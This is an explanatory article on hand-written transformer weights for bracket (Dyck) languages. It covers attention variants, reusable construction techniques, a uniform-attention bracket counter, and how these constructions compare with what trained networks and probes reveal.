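# Hand-built transformers for bracket languages and what they show about trained ones

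## Bracket languages, transformers and the practice of writing weights by hand

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It converts a sequence of symbols into vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a series of layers. The layers multiply by and add numbers called weights, which determine what the transformer computes. Normally, gradient descent finds the weights by adjusting them in small steps until the network does well on a large set of examples. A person can also work out on paper which weights make the network carry out a chosen algorithm, and type them in. The result is a construction, as opposed to a trained model. Researchers have written constructions for addition, sorting and many other tasks, but they keep returning to tasks that involve checking brackets.

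A construction proves that a solution exists, but not whether training will find that solution, a different one, or none. What a construction implies about trained models, if anything, is still an open question. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) calls relating such formal results to trained models "a central challenge" for the field.

### Balanced strings, depth and the stack

In formal language theory, a string is a finite sequence of symbols and a language is any set of strings. The Dyck languages are the sets of correctly nested bracket strings. Dyck-1 uses one type of bracket. A string belongs to it if no prefix contains more closing brackets than opening ones and the whole string contains equal numbers of each. The string `()(())` meets both conditions. The string `())(()` has three opening and three closing brackets but fails the first condition, because its third symbol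 is a closing bracket with no opening bracket left to match.

Dyck-k allows k types of bracket and also requires each closing bracket to match the type of the bracket it closes. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, give the usual examples of a valid string, `[()]`, and an invalid one, `([)]`. In the invalid string, the round brackets balance on their own and so do the square ones. Only the interleaving is wrong, so a separate counter for each type cannot catch the mistake.

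A stack can. Scan the string from left to right, put each opening bracket on top of a pile, and at each closing bracket take the top one off and compare types. The depth at a position is the height of the pile after that position, which equals the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The stack top is the most recently opened bracket that has not yet closed. For the string `([]())`:

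| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `[` | `]` | `(` | `)` | `)` |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Stack | `(` | `([` | `(` | `((` | `(` | empty |
| Position of the stack top | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | none |

The bracket on top of the stack can be far back in the input. After position 5 it is still the first symbol, and any number of short matched pairs could come between it and the current position.

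Dyck-(k, D) is the set of strings in Dyck-k whose depth never exceeds D. The string in the table belongs to Dyck-(2, 2) but not to Dyck-(2, 1). Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, studied this restricted version after earlier proofs that certain idealised transformers fail on the unbounded one. They defend the restriction partly by citing linguistic evidence that clauses nested inside the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep. Because the depth is bounded, only finitely many stacks can occur, so a machine with a finite number of states is enough. Dyck-(8, 10), one of the languages on which Yao and colleagues trained networks, still has 1 + 8 + 8² + … + 8¹⁰ possible stacks, or about 1.2 billion.

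Bracket languages are used as a test largely because of a theorem that Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger published in 1959. The theorem applies to context-free languages, which are generated by grammars whose rules each rewrite a single symbol regardless of its neighbours. It states that every such language can be built by taking a Dyck language, keeping only the strings that also belong to a particular regular language (one that a finite-state machine can check), and replacing each bracket with other symbols. For example, Dyck-2 yields the even-length palindromes over the letters a and b if we keep only the strings in which all the opening brackets come first, then replace each round bracket with a and each square bracket with b, so that `([])` becomes abba.

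This is a good reason to study brackets, but it doesn't mean that a network that handles Dyck-2 can also handle palindromes. The mapping discards whether each letter a was an opening or a closing bracket, so the middle of the string still has to be found. Brackets do isolate nesting and long-range dependence, which Wen and colleagues point to as common features of natural language and programming languages.

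### Recognition and generation

"Processing" a Dyck language can mean either of two tasks. The first is recognition, in which the network takes a whole string and accepts or rejects it. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual set-up. The network's output at one designated position, most often the last, becomes a probability, and the network accepts the string if that probability is at least one half.

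A generator takes a prefix and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Yao and colleagues say that a model generates a language if, for some fixed threshold ε > 0, the language consists of exactly the strings in which every symbol has probability at least ε given the symbols before it. For bracket languages, the depth and the stack top determine which symbols are permitted. After `([` in Dyck-2, the permitted symbols are `(`, `[` and `]`. In Dyck-(2, 2), the same prefix has reached the depth limit, so only `]` is permitted. The end-of-string marker is permitted only when the stack is empty.

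A generator has an easier task than a recognizer in one respect, because it has to be right only after valid prefixes. Assigning zero probability to the first illegal symbol already excludes the string. A recognizer must detect an error anywhere in the string and pass that information to the position where it gives its answer. The difference is small in theory, since Yao and colleagues show how to convert a generator into a recognizer, but it matters more in experiments. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) object that much empirical work trains networks on next-symbol prediction or on translating one string into another, then draws conclusions about theorems that concern only recognizers.

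Training a recognizer requires invalid strings, and random ones are too easy to reject. Of the roughly one million strings of 20 round brackets, only 16,796 balance, and a network that only compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets would correctly reject more than four fifths of the rest. Butoi and colleagues therefore create half of their candidates for invalid strings by making a few random edits to valid ones.

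### The parts of a transformer

The notation here roughly follows Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), whose *The Transformer Cookbook* collects techniques for writing algorithms into weights.

The network first looks up a vector for each symbol, called its embedding. Most of the later steps would otherwise ignore the order of the symbols, so the network also needs a positional encoding, which consists of numbers that depend on the symbol's position. The original transformer of 2017 added sines and cosines of different frequencies to the embedding. Constructions often use a simpler encoding, such as the number i/n for position i in a string of length n. zᵢ denotes the full vector at position i, including the positional encoding.

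Each layer then has two steps. The attention step moves information between positions. Three matrices of weights, Q, K and V, turn each vector into a query qᵢ = Qzᵢ, a key kᵢ = Kzᵢ and a value vᵢ = Vzᵢ. The score of position j from the standpoint of position i is the dot product of query and key, divided by a constant:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the length of the key vectors. A weighting function turns the scores into attention weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1, and the output at position i is the weighted average of the values, cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. A layer may run several such computations, called heads, side by side. Masking sets some of the scores to −∞, which gives those positions a weight of zero. Future masking does this for every j > i, so that each position draws only on itself and on earlier ones; language models work this way.

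The feed-forward step works on each position separately, with the same weights everywhere:

F(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here ReLU(x) = max(0, x), applied to each component, lets the network do more than linear arithmetic. A position can receive information from other positions only through attention.

Both steps add their results to their input through a residual connection, so the vector at each position accumulates contributions from layer to layer. People who write weights by hand rely heavily on this. They leave some components of the vector blank so that one layer can fill in a component and later layers can use it. Yang and colleagues compare the result to a straight-line program, in which each variable receives its value once.

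The last part, layer normalization, subtracts the mean of a vector's components from each component, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts the result by learned amounts. Engineers introduced it to make training faster, but it also affects what a network can compute. Without the small constant that software adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, the first two steps turn both (3, 1) and (0.03, 0.01) into (1, −1), so a small difference between components comes out as large as a big one. Some proofs rely on this amplification, while others leave out layer normalization.

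### Soft, hard and uniform attention

The weighting function is where theory most often departs from practice. Real transformers use softmax, which makes αᵢⱼ proportional to exp(sᵢⱼ). This is soft attention, and every visible position gets at least a little weight. Hard attention gives all the weight to the highest score. If several positions tie, unique hard attention picks one of them, either the leftmost or the rightmost, and average hard attention divides the weight equally among them. Uniform attention ignores differences altogether. For three visible positions with scores 2, 0 and 2:

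| Attention | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Unique hard, leftmost | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unique hard, rightmost | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average hard | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Uniform attention is the special case of soft attention in which all scores are equal. Average hard attention is a limiting case of soft attention. Multiplying the scores above by ten brings the soft weights to within about a billionth of the average-hard ones. Unique hard attention is further from anything a real network does, because it must pick one position even when scores are tied. Strobl and colleagues found that some authors use plain "hard attention" for the unique version and others use it for the average version, so readers of the original papers need to check which is meant.

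### Writing the weights

A task simpler than brackets shows how to write weights by hand. At every position, the transformer must compute what fraction of the symbols so far are the letter x. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a program that produces such weights automatically, uses this as its running example. Two components per position are enough. The embedding of x is (1, 0), and that of every other letter is (0, 0). Q and K are zero, so all scores are equal and attention is uniform, with future positions masked. V copies the first component into the second. The feed-forward weights are zero, and there is no positional encoding or layer normalization.

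On the string xacx, the first components are 1, 0, 0, 1. Attention averages them over the positions so far, and the residual connection stores the result in the blank second component, which then holds 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The network's only nonzero weights are two ones, one in the embedding and one in V. We can know that it works without a test set because the argument covers strings of any length.

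The construction works for strings of nearly any length, but it can fail on very long ones. Its attention weight at position i is 1/i, and Strobl and colleagues relay the point that a computer with a fixed number of bits per number will eventually round this to zero. Theorists usually respond by letting the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the string's length. Hard attention, convenient positional encodings and weights that depend on a maximum length are equally common idealisations. Each may be reasonable, but the proof then holds for the idealised transformer, and applying it to a trained one takes a further argument.

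### Proof, hypothesis and test object

Most constructions serve as existence proofs in the study of expressivity, which concerns whether any setting of the weights solves a task. Whether training finds such a setting is a question of learnability. Strobl and colleagues call expressivity "a prerequisite for trainability". Training must fail if no weights solve the task, but it may also fail when some do. Butoi and colleagues warn that the biases of the training procedure could make the set of problems that networks solve in practice much smaller than expressivity results suggest. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) observes that much of the literature is on expressivity and comparatively little on learnability.

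Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains the rankings for a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy, with separate lists for hand-coded and trained weights. In April 2026 the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. Training may still produce smaller ones, since the earliest trained entries had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters and the number fell as contestants found better architectures and training schedules. A hand-coded construction shows that a given size is enough for the task, but if training fails to reach that size, the training recipe may be as much the reason as the task.

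The second use of hand-written weights is as a hypothesis about what a trained model does. Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues reported in 2020 that in two-layer transformers trained on brackets, the second layer often attends to the stack top. Yao and colleagues then offered a two-layer construction that does the same thing as an explanation. This explanation needs its own evidence, since two networks can compute the same answers in different ways. Wen and colleagues tested whether trained solutions match the constructions and found that standard training does not typically produce the tidy stack-top pattern.

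Finally, researchers can use hand-built networks to test tools for explaining what goes on inside trained ones. The tools' explanations of trained networks are hard to check because nobody knows the true mechanism, whereas the mechanism of a hand-built network is known. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues, turns short human-readable programs, including one that checks balanced brackets, into transformer weights, so an experimenter can compare a tool's explanation with the program itself. But compiled networks are unusually clean, with no layer normalization and a separate set of dimensions for each intermediate variable. A tool could do well on them and still fail on a trained network that packs many variables into the same space. Lindner and colleagues tried to narrow that gap by using gradient descent to compress compiled models into fewer dimensions.

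## The reusable parts of a hand-built transformer

A network that checks brackets and a network that sorts numbers share most of their parts. Both average over earlier positions, copy values from one position to another, and turn numbers into yes-or-no answers. Yang and colleagues gathered these operations in the *Cookbook* from papers that each used their own notation and assumptions. For the 2026 edition, they added Python code and automatic tests for every construction.

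### Copying a value from another position

Because its query and key weights are zero, the letter-counting network above computes an average instead of a count. If C of the first i symbols are x, the output at position i is C/i, so one x in two symbols gives the same output as two in four. Many constructions leave counts in this form because all the counts at one position share a denominator, so the network can add and compare them directly. If every string starts with a special marker, a head can also easily compute 1/i by averaging a component that is 1 at the marker and 0 everywhere else.

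A lookup fetches the value stored at one particular position. Suppose position i holds a number q, the index of the position to read. The score then has to be highest at j = q. A query of (q, 1) and a key of (2j, −j²) achieve this, because their dot product is

2qj − j² = q² − (j − q)²

This is a parabola in j with its peak at q, and the score is lower by 1 at the two neighbouring positions. The distance between the highest score and the next highest is the gap, γ, and it determines how well the lookup survives under softmax. The *Cookbook* has four ways of encoding positions for lookups:

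| Encoding of position j | Numbers per position, for lengths up to N | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot: a 1 in slot j, 0 in all others | N | 1 |
| Nearly orthogonal random vectors | proportional to log N | 1 − 2ε |
| Layer-norm hash | 4 | shrinks as j grows |
| Parabola: j and j² | 2 | 1 |

The random vectors have dot products of at most ε with each other. They take less space than one-hot vectors only on long inputs. With ε = 1/4 and a failure probability of 1/N, the formula in the *Cookbook* gives about 1,460 dimensions for a thousand positions, which is more than the 1,000 that one-hot vectors need, but only about 2,800 for a million positions.

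The hash of x is the layer normalization of (x, 1, −x, −1). Normalization removes any common factor, so x/i and 1/i produce the same hash as x and 1, and the model can use a count to look up a position even when the count is available only as an average. But the gap between the score of the matching position and that of its neighbour shrinks quickly at later positions. Two equal hashes have a dot product of 4, and around position 100 the neighbouring position scores only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ less, a difference too small for 32-bit floating point to represent near 4.

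Position i can fetch its predecessor through a lookup with q = i − 1. A second method needs only the encoding (−1)ʲ. One head scores even positions higher, another scores odd positions higher, and both break ties in favour of the rightmost position. Odd positions then use the first head's result, and even positions use the second's.

Average hard attention divides its weight equally among tied positions, so the second method breaks ties by adding a small bias that grows with position. If the scores at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 0 and 2, adding j/3 at each position j gives 2.33, 0.67 and 3, and the rightmost of the tied positions gets all the attention. The bias must stay smaller than the gap between the highest score and the next highest, or a position with a lower original score could end up above the tied ones.

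### Logic in the feed-forward network

The feed-forward network works on one position at a time. With ReLU, it can exactly compute any function of one variable whose graph consists of finitely many connected straight pieces. It can also exactly compute some functions of two variables, such as min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y).

For Boolean logic, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A rule with m inputs needs at most 2ᵐ hidden units, one for each row of its truth table that makes it true. If k inputs are true in a row, that row's unit adds those inputs, subtracts the other inputs, subtracts k − 1, and applies ReLU. The rule "p and not a" is true only when p = 1 and a = 0, so its unit is ReLU(p − a). The unit for "p and a" is ReLU(p + a − 1).

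If-then takes two units. When x and y lie between 0 and 1,

ReLU(p + x − 1) + ReLU(y − p)

equals x if p = 1 and y if p = 0.

Testing whether x is greater than zero is harder, because the answer jumps from 0 to 1 and a ReLU network has no jumps. The usual substitute climbs from 0 to 1 over a margin ε:

(ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ε)) / ε

This is correct for x ≤ 0 and for x ≥ ε but returns a fraction in between, so the network's builder must ensure that x never falls between 0 and ε. A count stored as C/i can be as small as 1/i without being zero. For strings of up to N symbols, ε can therefore be at most 1/N, so the weight 1/ε must be at least N.

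ReLU networks also can't multiply two computed numbers x and y exactly. The *Cookbook* approximates the product with GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, with an error of at most ¼(|x| + |y|)³. For x = y = 0.1, that bound is 0.002, a fifth of the product.

The residual connection makes it harder to overwrite a value x, because it adds x back to the layer's output. Extra hidden units can cancel it exactly by computing ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for every component, since subtracting the first and adding the second contributes −x. People who run their constructions sometimes prefer a cruder method. In *The Art of Transformer Programming*, Leviathan (2023) multiplies the position encodings by 1,000,000 so that the token embedding added to them has almost no effect.

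### Three tokens through one layer

A small detector shows how these parts fit together. It should output 1 wherever the current letter is b and the previous one is a. The vector at position i has six components: a (1 for the letter a, 0 for b), i, i², the constant 1, and two blanks, for the predecessor's letter p and the answer r. The attention head is a predecessor lookup:

```
Q = [ 0  1  0 -1  0  0 ]     K = [ 0  2  0  0  0  0 ]
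    [ 0  0  0  1  0  0 ]         [ 0  0 -1  0  0  0 ]
```

V is a 6 × 6 matrix of zeros except for a 1 in row 5, column 1, which copies the letter into the first blank. The feed-forward network has a single hidden unit, for "p and not a":

```
W1 = [ -1  0  0  0  1  0 ]   b1 = 0
W2 = [  0  0  0  0  0  1 ] (as a column)   b2 = 0
```

With future masking and hard attention, and without the division by √d (a constant factor in Q would undo it), the string abb gives:

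| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | a | b | b |
| Input vector | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 4, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 9, 1, 0, 0) |
| Query | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Key | (2, −1) | (4, −4) | (6, −9) |
| Scores of visible positions | −1 | 1, 0 | 3, 4, 3 |
| Position with all the weight | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After attention | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 4, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 3, 9, 1, 0, 0) |
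| Answer r | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Position 1 has no predecessor, so it fetches its own letter. This is harmless here because one letter can't be both a and b. In other constructions the first position needs a special case.

### Joining parts

Joining two parts in sequence means stacking their layers. The second part often needs its inputs in different components from those where the first part leaves its outputs. This requires no extra layer, because the matrices that read the vector can also reorder, copy or delete components.

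To run two parts in parallel, the builder places their vectors end to end and pads every matrix with zeros, so that each part reads and writes only its own half. A detector for ab and another for ba would together use twelve components, or nine if they shared the three that encode position. Another layer could combine the two answers with a Boolean "or" to mark every change of letter. The *Cookbook* proves the parallel rule only for transformers without layer normalization. Layer normalization would compute a single mean and standard deviation over both halves, so each part could change the other's values.

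### Layer normalization as an amplifier

Some constructions use normalization to amplify a very small number whose sign encodes the answer. This works only if every component is equally small. Normalizing (0.001, −0.001, 0.5, −0.5), for example, gives roughly (0.003, −0.003, 1.41, −1.41), which leaves the first pair small. A feed-forward network therefore clips all components to the range from −0.001 to 0.001 before normalization, which then turns them into (1, −1, 1, −1). Storing each number next to its negative keeps the mean at zero, so normalization changes only the scale.

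Software adds a small constant to the variance, commonly 10⁻⁵, so the clipped vector comes out as about ±0.30 instead of ±1, and smaller signals end up even closer to zero. To run the construction, the builder has to shrink the constant or keep the signal well above the constant's square root, about 0.003. The placement of the normalization also matters. Most current transformers normalize the input of each step and leave the residual path unnormalized, while several published constructions follow the 2017 design and normalize after the addition.

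### From hard attention to softmax

Under softmax, the detector's answers on abb are 0, 0.73 and 0.21 instead of 0, 1 and 0. Doubling Q brings them to 0, 0.88 and 0.11. A second hidden unit can then round them:

r = 2 ReLU(p − a − ¼) − 2 ReLU(p − a − ¾)

This sends everything below ¼ to 0 and everything above ¾ to 1, so the answers are again exact. The doubled Q is enough for strings of any length, at least in exact arithmetic, because the scores fall off with the square of the distance and the wrong positions together never get more than about 0.21 of the weight.

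With one-hot encodings, all the wrong positions tie at zero, so their combined weight grows with their number. In such cases the *Cookbook* multiplies the queries by log(8N)/γ. Each wrong position then has at most 1/(8N) of the weight, which keeps the error within ¼, small enough for rounding to remove. The factor is only about 9 for a thousand positions and 16 for a million. Tie-breaking needs a much larger factor, because a bias of j/n separates neighbours by only 1/n. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) scales those scores by a multiple of n.

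Trained networks have a related problem because their attention spreads out over long inputs. *TabICLv2* (2026), a paper on a transformer for tabular data, discusses a remedy called Scalable Softmax, which multiplies scores by log n and a learned constant. Other proposed growth rates range from the square root of log n to the square of log n. Hayase and Karakida (2026) show in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* that the right rate depends on how many competitors have scores close to the maximum. The lookups above differ in this respect, since a parabola has few close competitors while a one-hot encoding has n − 1 equally distant ones.

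### Why something has to grow with length

Some dependence on length is unavoidable for many tasks. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that changing one of n input symbols changes any output of a softmax transformer by at most a constant times 1/n, provided the transformer has fixed weights, bounded position encodings and no operation that magnifies small differences without limit. Yet one symbol can decide whether a string of brackets balances. Such a transformer can still put valid strings on one side of a threshold and invalid ones on the other, but the margin between them shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. Yang, Chiang and colleagues point out that this prevents parts from being joined when one part's outputs differ by 1/n and the next part needs inputs of 0 or 1.

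Four known ways around the limit each drop one of Hahn's assumptions. The builder can scale the attention scores with input length, round intermediate values, use layer normalization without the small constant, or let the position encodings grow with position. The detector uses the last method, encoding position i as i and i².

Encodings that grow with position lose precision in floating point. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number only up to 2²⁴, or 4,096², so after about position 4,096, rounding begins to erase the difference of 1 that the parabola depends on. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, can represent every whole number only up to 256, or 16², so the same problem starts after position 16. Precision that grows with the input solves this in theory, but an actual network needs either a maximum length that suits its number format or encodings with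 small entries, such as one-hot vectors, which make the network wider.

Fixed precision can also turn softmax into exact hard attention. This happens when the scaled gap between the highest score and the others is so large that the exponentials of the lower scores round to zero.

Uniformity concerns how far a construction may depend on input length. Yang and colleagues let position encodings and numerical precision depend on the actual length n, and let the weights depend on a maximum length N, provided the author states how fast the network grows and how hard the numbers are to compute. Without the last condition, an encoding could be any function of n, so it could store, for each n, whether computer program number n ever halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

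Even a simple position encoding such as i/n requires knowing the length n at the start. A recognizer can use it because it has the whole string, but a generator doesn't know how long its string will be. Yang, Chiang and colleagues give versions for generators that break ties with 1/j, but these need a scaling factor of i² where n would otherwise be enough. In practice the builder fixes a maximum length N, computes every encoding and margin for that length, and accepts that the network may fail on longer strings. The bracket counter in the next section needs such a limit only if the network itself has to output a clean 0 or 1.

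### What the work costs

Most of these difficulties disappear when the task is small and the context is short. *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes a softmax network in the style of GPT-2 that continues the sequence aabaabaab. It has one head, eight components per position and a context of five tokens with one-hot positions. Each position splits its attention equally between the last two tokens, whose values are 1 for a and −1 for b. An average of 1 means that both were a, so b comes next, and an average of 0 means that a comes next. The query weights are 1,024, so each of the other tokens gets about 10⁻¹⁵⁷ of the attention. Setting the weights took an evening, and the network got all 27 test predictions right. Its author removed the feed-forward network, which the task didn't need, and the layer normalization, which was "annoying to work around".

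Leviathan kept layer normalization and wrote programs for search, sorting and decimal addition on a standard decoder, the type of transformer behind most language models. He estimates that each program takes at most a few hours to write. The simplest prints "Hello World!" with 72 parameters and no layers. It needs three dimensions because normalization in two dimensions would leave only two distinguishable points. Leviathan also says that training would be unlikely to find some of his programs.

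Hand-coding a transformer for ordinary language takes much more work. Hand-coded transformers can translate a toy set of about 150 English sentences into French, and can judge whether sentences are grammatical on a set of a couple of hundred. The grammar checker takes about 1,800 lines of code. Every word needs an entry listing its properties (noun, singular, past tense), and each grammatical relation, such as an adjective modifying the noun after it, needs its own query and key. The results are also hard to compare with those of trained models, because a programmer can add a rule for a sentence that fails, and that sentence is then no longer a fair test. A serious attempt to match a trained transformer of similar size might take several person-years. Compilers such as Tracr automate the choice of weights, but someone still has to supply the algorithm.

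## Counting brackets with uniform attention

Dyck-1 needs only a counter instead of a full stack, because with a single type of bracket every item on the stack is the same and only the height matters. The count must never fall below zero and must end at zero. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) showed how uniform attention can do the counting in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, and Yang and colleagues wrote the idea out as a two-layer recognizer. The recognizer resembles the letter-counting network from the first section, with a second average on top.

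### Two averages with a ReLU between them

The vector at each position has four components. The first, oᵢ, is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, and the other three are blank. Attention is uniform in both layers, with future masking. Let Bᵢ be the balance after position i, which is the same as the depth except that it can go negative in an invalid string. The network fills in the blanks one at a time:

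- The first attention step averages o over the prefix and stores the result, Bᵢ/i.
- The first feed-forward step computes an error signal, Eᵢ = ReLU(−Bᵢ/i), which is positive wherever closing brackets outnumber opening ones and zero everywhere else.
- The second attention step averages the errors, tᵢ = (E₁ + … + Eᵢ)/i.

The string is in Dyck-1 exactly when Bₙ/n and tₙ are both zero at the last position, n. For the string `())(`:

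| Position i | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
| oᵢ | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Balance Bᵢ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bᵢ/i | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Error Eᵢ | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average error tᵢ | 0 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/12 |

The string has two brackets of each kind, so its final balance is zero. The network still rejects it because the final average error is 1/12. The opening bracket at position 4 brings the balance back to zero, but errors are never negative, so nothing later can cancel the error at position 3. A network without the second average would accept this string. Some training data would never penalize that mistake, such as the data in *Patterning* (2026), which leave out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order.

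The network has six nonzero weights, each 1 or −1: two in the embedding, one in each V and two in the feed-forward step. It needs neither hard attention nor a positional encoding, since the mask determines which symbols each average covers. Its main difference from a standard transformer is that it has no layer normalization.

A generator needs only one layer, because after a valid prefix, a closing bracket is legal if Bᵢ/i is above zero, and the string may end if it is exactly zero. But Yang and colleagues cite a proof that a single-layer transformer can't recognize Dyck languages unless its size grows with the length of the string.

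### The margin for a yes or no

So far, someone outside the network has to check that two numbers are exactly zero. To output 1 or 0 itself, the network needs another layer with the threshold function from the previous section. The function's margin ε can be no larger than the smallest nonzero value that occurs, which is 1/n for the final balance and 1/n² for the average error. The average error is 1/n² when the only error is a balance of −1 at the last position.

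Among strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, the hardest to reject have their only error one position before the end, as `())(` does. Longer examples put more matched pairs in front, as in `()())(`. Their average error is 1/(n(n − 1)). With a fixed ε of 0.01, the threshold function returns 1 for a string of 10 symbols, but only 0.76 for 12 symbols and 0.01 for 100. Hahn's theorem describes this kind of shrinking margin. Changing a single bracket changes Bₙ/n by only 2/n.

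The builder therefore fixes a maximum length N and sets ε to 1/N², which requires a weight of a million for strings of up to 1,000 symbols. Applying a threshold with margin 1/N to each error before averaging reduces the required weight. Every error is then 0 or 1, so the average error of an invalid prefix sequence is at least 1/N, and no weight has to exceed N.

### Several counters at once

Bhattamishra and colleagues designed the construction for a larger family of languages, called Shuffle-Dyck. A string in Shuffle-k interleaves k Dyck-1 strings, each with its own type of bracket. Every type must balance on its own, but different types may cross, so `([)]` is in Shuffle-2 but not in Dyck-2. These languages require only a separate counter for each type. The embedding has two components for each type. They are +1 and −1 for an opening bracket of that type, −1 and +1 for a closing one, and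 zeros for brackets of other types. A single attention head then computes all k balances at once, each divided by the position.

The same averaging can check Boolean expressions in prefix notation, where each operator comes before its arguments. The counter holds the number of arguments still missing. It starts at 1, an operator with r arguments adds r − 1, and a constant (0 or 1) subtracts 1. For the expression ∧ ~ 0 1 ("not 0, and 1"), the counter runs through 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0. The construction works for any set of counters in which each symbol adds or subtracts a fixed amount.

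Counting with uniform attention fails when a symbol's effect depends on its place in the string. In a variant called Reset-Dyck-1, the symbol # cancels everything before it, so `#()` is valid and `(#)` is not. Both strings contain the same symbols and end in the same one, so a single layer without positional encodings produces the same output for both. Trained networks showed the same limit, with one-layer networks getting 45% of strings right at the lengths they had trained on. Two-layer networks got 100% right at those lengths and 99% on longer strings.

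Depth limits are a problem for a different reason. The average is 1 after `(`, `((` and `(((`, so the network can't distinguish these depths. This doesn't matter for Dyck-1, where another opening bracket is always legal, but it does for Dyck-(1, 2), where networks without positional encodings got only 8% of strings right at training lengths. A start marker with value 0 would remove the tie by making the averages 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

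### Counting in trained networks

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained small transformers on 10,000 valid strings per language, mostly of 2 to 50 symbols. At each position, the network had to predict every symbol that could legally come next, and a test string counted as correct only if all the predictions were right. On Dyck-1, networks without positional encodings scored 100% on strings of up to 150 symbols. On Shuffle-2, the percentage of correct strings depended heavily on how the network received information about position:

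| Positional information | 2–50 symbols | 52–100 | 102–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future masking only | 100 | 100 | 93.0 |
| Absolute encodings | 100 | 85.2 | 63.3 |
| Relative encodings | 100 | 51.6 | 3.8 |

The paper suggests that positional encodings hurt because longer strings use some that were absent from training. The construction uses only the mask, and the trained networks also did best that way.

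Each figure is an average over the five best of many combinations of settings, so the results show what training can achieve after a search over settings. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* reported much worse results on longer Dyck-1 strings in 2026.

The Dyck-1 result is harder to achieve than it may look, because every balanced string has depth 1 just before its last bracket. On a string of 150 symbols, a network that counts by averaging must therefore distinguish 1/149 from 0, though its training data never required it to distinguish a value smaller than 1/49 from 0.

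To find out how the networks worked, Bhattamishra and colleagues examined the smallest one that generalized well on Shuffle-2. Its attention was nearly uniform, and its value vectors for opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar magnitudes. For each bracket type, the attention outputs correlated with depth divided by length at about 0.99.

The correlation alone would be weak evidence, because a network can encode a quantity that it never uses. The attention pattern is stronger evidence. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that one layer with one head was enough for these languages. If attention in such a network is uniform and there is no positional encoding, the only information a position receives from the rest of the string is an average that depends on the counts, so the network has almost no way to solve the task without using them.

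The network trained on Boolean expressions is compatible with the construction, although its values are different. The construction gives an operator with three arguments the value 2 and an operator with one argument the value 0. In the trained network, the first value was almost three times the second. Adding 1 to every value in the construction gives 3 and 1, which is close to that ratio. This raises every average by exactly 1, which a later step can subtract.

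Yang and colleagues cite this work for the claim that transformers learn to simulate the recognizer when trained. The experiments do not fully support that claim, because they used only valid strings and so did not require an error signal or a second average. They support the first half of the construction but leave the second untested.

The first half also appears outside formal languages. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, so that the few remaining connections could be traced by hand. One of their tests was whether a model closes a list with one square bracket or two. In the model they examined, an attention head that scores all positions almost equally averages a signal that is active at opening brackets. A head two layers later responds only if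 that average is above a threshold.

This circuit adds up opening brackets without subtracting closing ones, so it is only part of a counter. But it has the same weakness as the construction, because its average shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long lists, and it did stop closing nested lists correctly as they grew longer. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they may also rely on an average.

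### Depth that can be decoded and depth that is used

In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained one-layer networks with four heads on Dyck-1, Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. To look for depth in these networks, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict the depth of one bracket type at a position from the network's final vector there. The probes were accurate, while control probes trained on scrambled depths did little better than chance.

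The "stack" in the title is effectively a set of counters. The probes recovered the height of each stack, and these languages never require a network to store the order of different brackets.

In *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) reports that linear probes were more accurate than their controls by 49 percentage points for Dyck-1 and by 86 for one of the counters in Shuffle-6. Tiwari and colleagues think depth is easier to decode with more bracket types because each counter then changes less often. The averaging may also partly explain the smaller gap for Dyck-1. A network that stores depth divided by position represents depth 2 as 0.5 at position 4 and as 0.05 at position 40, which makes it hard for a linear probe to assign both to the same class.

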